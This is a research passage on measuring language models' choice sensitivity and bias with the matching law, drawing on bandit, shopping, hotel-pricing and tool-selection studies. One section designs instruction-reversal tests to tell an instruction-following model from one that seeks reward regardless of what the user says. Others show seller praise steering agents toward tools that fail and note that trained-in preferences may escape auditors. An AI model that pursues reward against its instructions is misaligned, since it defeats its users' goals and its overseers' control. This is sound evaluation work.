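Austin and colleagues tested labels that seem to carry information about the reward. In their bandit task, some names gave a rank, such as "Highest Reward" or "Lowest Reward". Others relied on general knowledge, such as a heavy parka and a tank top when the task was to recommend clothing for cold weather. The best option had the most promising name in the helpful condition, and it swapped names with the worst option in the misleading condition. The neutral names were random strings.

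The outcome measure was regret, which is the reward a model missed as a share of the most it could have missed. It ranges from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. A chooser that tries each option once and then stays with the best has a regret of 0.15. The table shows the results for the clothing task, in which the rewards were fixed at 75, 50 and 25.

| Model | Type of name | Regret with helpful names | With misleading names | With neutral names |
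|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Rank | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Clothing | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | Rank | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | Clothing | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Rank | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Clothing | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst item on every turn of all ten runs. Gemini mostly tried all three options and settled on the best, whatever their names were. In the farming task, its regret stayed between 0.15 and 0.17 for every type of name. Only the clothing names affected Gemini much. But Gemini had no limit on its reasoning, while OLMo and Qwen were limited to 150 tokens, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. With only ten runs per condition, small differences could also be due to chance.

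These results don't necessarily show that the models preferred the names. An option called "Highest Reward" is a sensible one to try first, and OLMo never saw the rewards that would have corrected a mistaken expectation. In a matching fit, choices based on that expectation would still look like a strong label preference. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could use a prewritten history that shows the past rewards from every option. If the label effect persists with that history in the prompt, it is not due to missing information.

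### Testing whether a bias is stable

Once the regression has removed position and label effects, any bias left in i might reflect a preference for the option itself. A stable preference should stay about the same across reward ratios, wordings, sessions and model versions.

The regression assumes that the preference i is the same at every reward ratio. If the preference grows steadily with the log reward ratio, the change will be included in the sensitivity estimate. The experimenter can detect other departures by fitting some ratios and predicting the rest. The indifference ratio is a good place to check because the fit predicts equal choice there. If the language model clearly prefers option 1 at that ratio, the assumption that i is constant is wrong.

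The size and sign of the rewards are also worth varying. The base prize made little difference on average in Foster's game, but in one condition Gemma 4's immediate answers favoured Left 21% of the time at a base prize of 10 dollars, 40% at 100 dollars and 25% at 1,000 dollars. Austin and colleagues found that most label effects shrank when rewards were negative. When they lowered every reward in the clothing task by 100, regret with misleading ranks fell from 1.00 to 0.38 for OLMo and from 0.90 to 0.15 for Qwen.

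Rewording the prompt can change a bias just as much. When Buchanan and Foster offered Ministral 3 two identical portfolios, it gave one label an average of 96% of the probability under the main wording but 64% under a compact format. For Gemma 2, the figure rose from 60% under the main wording to 91% under a third wording. In Crow Tech's test, adding one sentence about coffee served without milk raised the share of choices for "bitter" over "sweet" from 10% to almost 100%.

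Some changes in response to wording are reasonable, though. Austin and colleagues warned Gemini that names might be misleading, and its regret when clothing names were misleading fell from 0.56 to 0.18. The warning was relevant to the choice, so a sensible chooser should respond to it. A fair test compares wordings that give the same information about the options.

An average across wordings can also hide reversals. Suppose ten wordings give identity terms with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the average is about 0.04 to 0.76, so the model favours option 1 on average. But if the terms are normally distributed, about one in five new wordings would make it favour option 2. The experimenter should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

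For a language model, a new session is a new context. The bias should have the same direction in most runs, which rules out lock-in where different runs settle on different options. It should also persist when the model can see its own earlier choices. Foster asked models to choose between two letters with equal probability. Without a record of its choices, GPT-6 Luna picked the letter named in the instruction 94% of the time. With the record in the prompt, it mostly alternated, and the figure fell to 55%. Gemma 4's figure fell from 74% to 50% for the same reason. A bias estimated from separate questions would therefore have poorly predicted either model's choices in a series.

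The company running the model might matter too. Crow Tech reached Llama 3.3 70B through 13 providers, and the model's share of first-word choices was 68% on one and 76% on another. But the providers shared only about 1,200 planned trials, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

There is less evidence about successive versions of a model. Buchanan and Foster found that Gemma 2 favoured the first option and Gemma 4 the second, but those models also differ in size. Gemma 4 favoured the first option in Foster's game, so a position habit may not even carry over between tasks within one version. Further training can change the habit. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion and to ignore position, and in one of the two resulting models the position habit fell from 0.17 to almost exactly zero.

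The experimenter should therefore repeat the same prompts on each new version and record its exact identifier. Buchanan and Foster used dated identifiers for several closed models, but their identifier for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ended in "latest", and a provider can later point such an identifier to a different model. If a bias passes the other tests but changes with the next version, it can still be a stable preference of the version tested.

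## What could the parameters tell us about a model in deployment?

Suppose a company uses a language model as an agent that books hotels or calls one of two search tools. To fit the matching equation to the agent's choices, we must first decide what counts as reward, and "reward" could mean at least three things here.

Payoffs stated in the prompt, such as prices or customer ratings, are the easiest to study because the experimenter can set them. The fitted sensitivity measures how strongly the model's choices depend on the stated number. Buyers prefer lower prices, so sensitivity to price is normally negative.

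Reward can also mean an outcome the model sees in its context, such as a search tool that returned the right page or a seller that delivered on time. Using a model does not change its weights, so a tool's failure in one session affects a later one only if software puts a record of it into the prompt. *Toolflation* (2026), a study of agents that choose tools, starts a new session for every question because deployed agents normally work that way, and its agents had to choose based on the tools' descriptions.

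If the agent has a memory, the fitted sensitivity depends on the memory software as well as the model. Suppose tool A has failed on 9 of 90 calls and tool B on 1 of 10, so both fail 10% of the time. If the memory stores only failures, the model would see nine for A and one for B, and would have good reason to prefer B.

Finally, developers call the score used to adjust a model's weights during training a "reward." We can't tell from choice data what that score measured. One developer might have rewarded correct answers, and another, answers that human raters liked. If working tools led to higher scores in both cases, both models could learn to choose them and end up with the same sensitivity to a tool's success.

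### A rule in the prompt

Even when the reward is clear, instructions can change how a model responds to it. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models play rock–paper–scissors, choosing between two opponents, Sam and Alex, on every trial. For the first 40 trials, playing the weaker opponent, say Sam, gave a 70% chance of winning, a 15% chance of a tie and a 15% chance of losing. The odds then switched, making Alex the better choice for another 40 trials. Some prompts included a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which was true only at first. They also tested each version with extended reasoning on and off.

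The rule made all four models slower to follow the changed odds, some much more than others. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt describe GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast as almost completely rigid, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed flexible and Gemini 3 Flash was comparatively responsive. Extended reasoning had a limited effect that varied between models.

Some reliance on the rule is reasonable, because a user who says that Sam is weak presumably wants the model to use that information. But 40 trials should be enough to outweigh it. Suppose Sam now won 70% of games and lost 15%. A model that started with million-to-one odds that Sam was still weak should reach even odds once Sam had nine more wins than losses, which would take about 16 games.

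A model can be slow to follow changed odds without having a low sensitivity in the matching law's sense. The table shows three invented models, each assumed to win 70% of games against the weaker opponent and 15% against the stronger one.

| | Choices of Sam when Sam is weaker | Choices of Sam when Alex is weaker | Sensitivity a | Bias b towards Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90% | 10% | 1.4 | 1 |
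| Rule adds a constant preference for Sam | 98.5% | 45% | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Rule makes the model ignore outcomes | 95% | 95% | 0 | 19 |

In the second row, only the model's bias has changed, although the model seems much less responsive after the switch. The near-complete rigidity of GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast would imply a sensitivity near 0. The fitted sensitivity and bias would describe a model together with its prompt, so a company that edits the prompt should measure them again.

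### Choosing products

Shopping experiments come closer to deployment, and some estimate a slope that we can read as a sensitivity. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, then fitted a logit model that includes the logarithm of price. In that model, the ratio of any two products' choice probabilities is a power function of the ratio of their prices, as in the matching law.

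The default prompt asked for a good product for a typical person. Another version told the model to ignore position and added "The user is price sensitive." The table gives the price slope under each prompt and the price increase, calculated from the published coefficients, that would cancel the advantage of being in the top row.

| Model | Price slope, default prompt | Price slope, price-sensitive user | Value of the top row, default prompt | Value of the top row, price-sensitive user |
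|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.74 | −5.64 | 105% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.59 | −9.24 | 97% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.96 | −6.61 | 40% | −3% |

With the default prompt, doubling a product's price cut the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it to 30% of what they had been. When the prompt said the user was price sensitive, doubling the price cut the odds to 2%. The instruction to disregard position cannot explain the difference, because on its own it hardly changed the price slopes. The sentence about price sensitivity therefore made the models three to six times as sensitive to price. It also greatly reduced the money value of a place in the top row, partly because the models' position habit weakened but mainly because price mattered more.

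Different models also respond very differently to the same prompt. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between real New York hotels with randomised prices. Five models chose the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of cases. Among the 21 that clearly preferred lower prices, the slope for log price ranged from −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B to −7.02 for GPT-5.4. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at an average of $393.

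Kireyev also compared a formula based on the logarithm of price with one based on price itself. The logarithm fitted better for ten models and price itself for another ten, with one tie. Price itself tended to fit better for the models most sensitive to price, which means they responded more to differences in dollars than to ratios. The generalized matching law uses ratios, so it would describe those models poorly.

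Kireyev's slopes are finite even though the temperature was 0, where a model choosing only by price would always take the cheaper room. The hotels differed in many ways besides price, and the fitted formula could not account for every choice. The slope therefore reflects both how strongly price affects the model's choices and how well the formula describes them, so these slopes are not directly comparable with those from the mock shop.

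### Praise and position

Sellers write much of what an agent reads, and their wording can act as a bias. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, to call one of two tools. When the descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool about 86% of the time. In an earlier exploratory test with neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool only 21% of the time. Adding several kinds of praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points.

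The praise affected the choice of tool even when it led to failure. In some trials, one tool had a numerical limit too small for the job, such as a maximum of 3 recipients for an email to 120 people. GPT-5.4-nano chose that tool in 16% of these trials when it wasn't praised and 51% when it was. If reward means finishing the task, the praise often outweighed the difference between success and failure. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

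*BiasBusters* (2025) tested how models choose between tools that do the same job. Most models strongly preferred either a particular tool or a particular position, and only a few had both preferences. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools the models favoured but did not remove the bias.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured such a bias in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They added a sales claim to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. The premium at that point is closely related to the indifference ratio. In six conditions, GPT-4o's premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The six claims would have looked about equally strong from choice rates alone, because the model chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time in every condition when prices were equal.

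The premium depends on both the strength of the claim and the model's response to price. "Recommended by audio experts" carried a premium of 19.8% for GPT-4o but only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, although both chose the recommended product more often at equal prices. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude's small premium to its steep response to price. When they offered two otherwise identical products with a 10% price difference, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet chose the more expensive one about 1% of the time, while Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. A large premium for Nova Micro could therefore simply reflect its weak response to price.

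### Preferences that training puts in

A developer can also change how a model trades one feature of reward against another. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using the portfolio task described earlier. They chose a target for the risk parameter β and calculated the log odds that a chooser with that β would have for each pair of portfolios. They then adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between its log odds and the calculated log odds.

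Both versions came from the same original model. One had a target risk aversion of 0.0001, which is almost indifference to risk, and the other had a target of 0.0045. On pairs outside the training data, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. By those estimates, the first version would choose a portfolio with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40% over one with 10% and 30% about 87% of the time, and the second would do so 27% of the time. Training also raised κ, which works like sensitivity in this task, from 0.039 to 1.00 in the first version and 0.72 in the second.

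The result is good evidence that the estimation method works, because the method recovered values that the researchers had put in. But the held-out pairs used the same kind of question as the training data, so the result does not show that either model would treat risk the same way in other decisions. In principle, a developer could train a model in the same way to have a chosen sensitivity and bias on a matching task. An auditor who later measured those values would not know whether the developer had chosen them or they were a by-product of other training.

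### Usage logs or planned tests?

In a company's existing logs of its agent's choices, past choices determine which outcomes appear. Fitting the equation to these logs can therefore produce a slope near 1 even when the agent ignores reward, as in the bandit example earlier.

Success rates in logs can also be misleading, because agents may use different tools for different work. Suppose two tools are equally good, and each succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. An agent sends 80 of 100 easy tasks to tool A and 80 of 100 hard tasks to tool B, and the rest to the other tool. Tool A succeeds on 82 of its 100 tasks and tool B on 58 of its 100. From the log, an analyst might conclude that A is much better and that the agent prefers it for its success rate, when the agent is sorting tasks by difficulty.

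If the agent has no memory, the log also contains outcomes that the agent had no record of when it made later choices. Suppose its use of a tool falls in the month after the tool starts failing. The model cannot have learned from the failures, so something else must have caused the drop, such as a new description, a lower position in the list or an engineer's change to the prompt.

Planned tests avoid these problems because the experimenter sets the rewards and positions. The test should use the deployed configuration, including its system prompt, tools, memory, reasoning setting and temperature. Reasoning can greatly change a model's choices. When Kireyev let Phi-4 Mini reason before choosing, the amount it would pay for one extra point of review score fell from $1,020 to $147.

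A planned test may still predict live behaviour poorly. Buecheler and colleagues caution that in a real shop a sales claim competes with searches, reviews and several steps of navigation. Logs can make the tests more realistic because they record the tasks, prices and success rates that the agent meets. A company could also randomise the order of equivalent tools in a small share of live sessions, so that its log includes some choices for which position was independent of everything else.

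### A test protocol

For an agent that chooses between two tools with different success rates, a reasonable protocol would be:

1. Record the exact model version and the full configuration, then keep both fixed during the test.
2. Write histories that show 20 past calls to each tool. For example, 16 successes against 4 gives a reward ratio of 4 to 1. Use a new session for every choice.
3. Run a small pilot to find ratios at which the agent sometimes picks each tool.
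4. Choose seven ratios on both sides of 1. At each, combine both positions with both labels, and write the prompt in at least ten ways that give the same information.
5. Repeat the test with no difference between the tools except their success rates, to measure the response to reward without competing descriptions.
6. Repeat it with any rule or goal removed from the instructions, and with the success rates stated directly instead of shown as a history.
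7. Let the agent build its own history in a separate set of runs, and reverse the better tool halfway through. This shows whether it locks in or adapts.
8. Fit the logistic regression with separate terms for position and label, leaving out one ratio at a time to check that the fit predicts it.

Step 4 gives 280 prompts, and five answers to each make 1,400 choices. More answers to the same prompts would soon stop improving the estimate. If the true sensitivity varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten wordings leave a standard error of at least 0.09 for the average, however many answers the experimenter collects. With 40 wordings, that minimum falls to 0.05. Testing few products causes the same problem. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each category, and they warn that this limits how far their results apply to new products.

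The results should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the test. The entries below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version identifier, system prompt, memory off, reasoning on, temperature 1 |
| Reward | Successful calls in a prewritten history |
| Range of programmed ratios | 1:4 to 4:1 |
| Sensitivity, with 95% interval | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Bias towards tool A after removing position and label | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.0) |
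| Effect of being listed first | Multiplies the odds by 2.7 |
| Spread between wordings | Sensitivity from 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Error on ratios left out of the fit | 4 percentage points |
| Runs with the agent's own history that locked in | 35% |
| Sensitivity with the rule removed | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) |

The report should also include the raw choice counts so that others can fit a different equation. If the agent almost always picks the better tool, the report should give only a lower bound on sensitivity.

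### Does high sensitivity mean that a model wants reward?

A model that simply does what the user asks can have as steep a slope as one that is trying to get reward for its own sake, so a steep slope alone can't distinguish them. In the planet experiment, the models were told to find as much gold as they could, so a model following instructions would respond strongly to gold. In the mock shop, one sentence about the user made the price slopes several times steeper without any change to the weights.

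The experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing the instructions so that each explanation predicts different choices. The table compares a model that follows the user's instructions with one that collects coins whatever the user says.

| Instruction | Slope if the model follows instructions | Slope if it collects coins regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Collect as many coins as you can | Positive | Positive |
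| No goal stated | Probably positive | Positive |
| The coins do not matter | About 0 | Positive |
| Collect as few coins as you can | Negative | Positive |

With no stated goal, a helpful model may assume that the user would like more coins, so only the last two rows can distinguish between the explanations. A positive slope in those rows would be a reason to investigate further, though it could also come from a misread instruction or a habit of choosing the larger number. The experimenter could check for these by asking the model to restate the instruction, and by using a task in which the larger number is the worse result.

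Even a clear reversal would not show whether a model was pursuing its training reward. People who worry about reward-seeking AI are often concerned with the score used in training, which is different from the coins in the prompt. If training rewarded obedience, a model pursuing that reward would also collect few coins when told to, so its slope would reverse just as a simply helpful model's would. Low sensitivity to coins would not rule out such a motive either.

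### Detecting changes between versions

The two parameters are better suited to the more modest job of detecting changes in a model's choices. If the sensitivity is 0.8, we can run the same test on each new version and see whether the estimate stays about the same, without needing to know why it has that value.

Allouah and colleagues ran their shopping test in early August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4's price slope went from −1.62 to −1.74, a change of about one standard error, which is well within chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row rose from 0.34 to 0.66 in log odds, a change of more than five standard errors. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview version, a slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top one. The share of choices going to one fitness watch fell by about 25 percentage points,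 although the products on sale were the same.

Monitoring both parameters can reveal changes that the overall choice rate would not show. For example, an update might make an agent less sensitive to success rates but more biased towards tool A, currently the better tool. The effects of these two changes on the choice rate could almost cancel out, as in the table at the start, and a company tracking only that rate would notice nothing until tool B became the better one.

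The test has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. With a thousand independent choices per version, as in the earlier worked example, the standard error of the difference between two sensitivities is about 0.10, which gives the experimenter an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.3. With four times as many choices, the experimenter would have the same chance of detecting a change of about 0.15. Using the same prompts for both versions also helps, because some of the variation between wordings cancels out.

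If a company tests 20 parameters every month at the 5% level, about one will appear to have changed each month by chance, so the company should repeat a test before acting on the result. It should also check that the temperature and system prompt haven't changed, because changing either could alter the estimates even if the model is the same.

A confirmed change is not necessarily a fault, since higher sensitivity to price could suit one customer and harm another. To judge how much the change matters, the company could run both versions on the same realistic tasks and compare the money spent or the number of tasks completed. It could then read the transcripts where the two versions chose differently.
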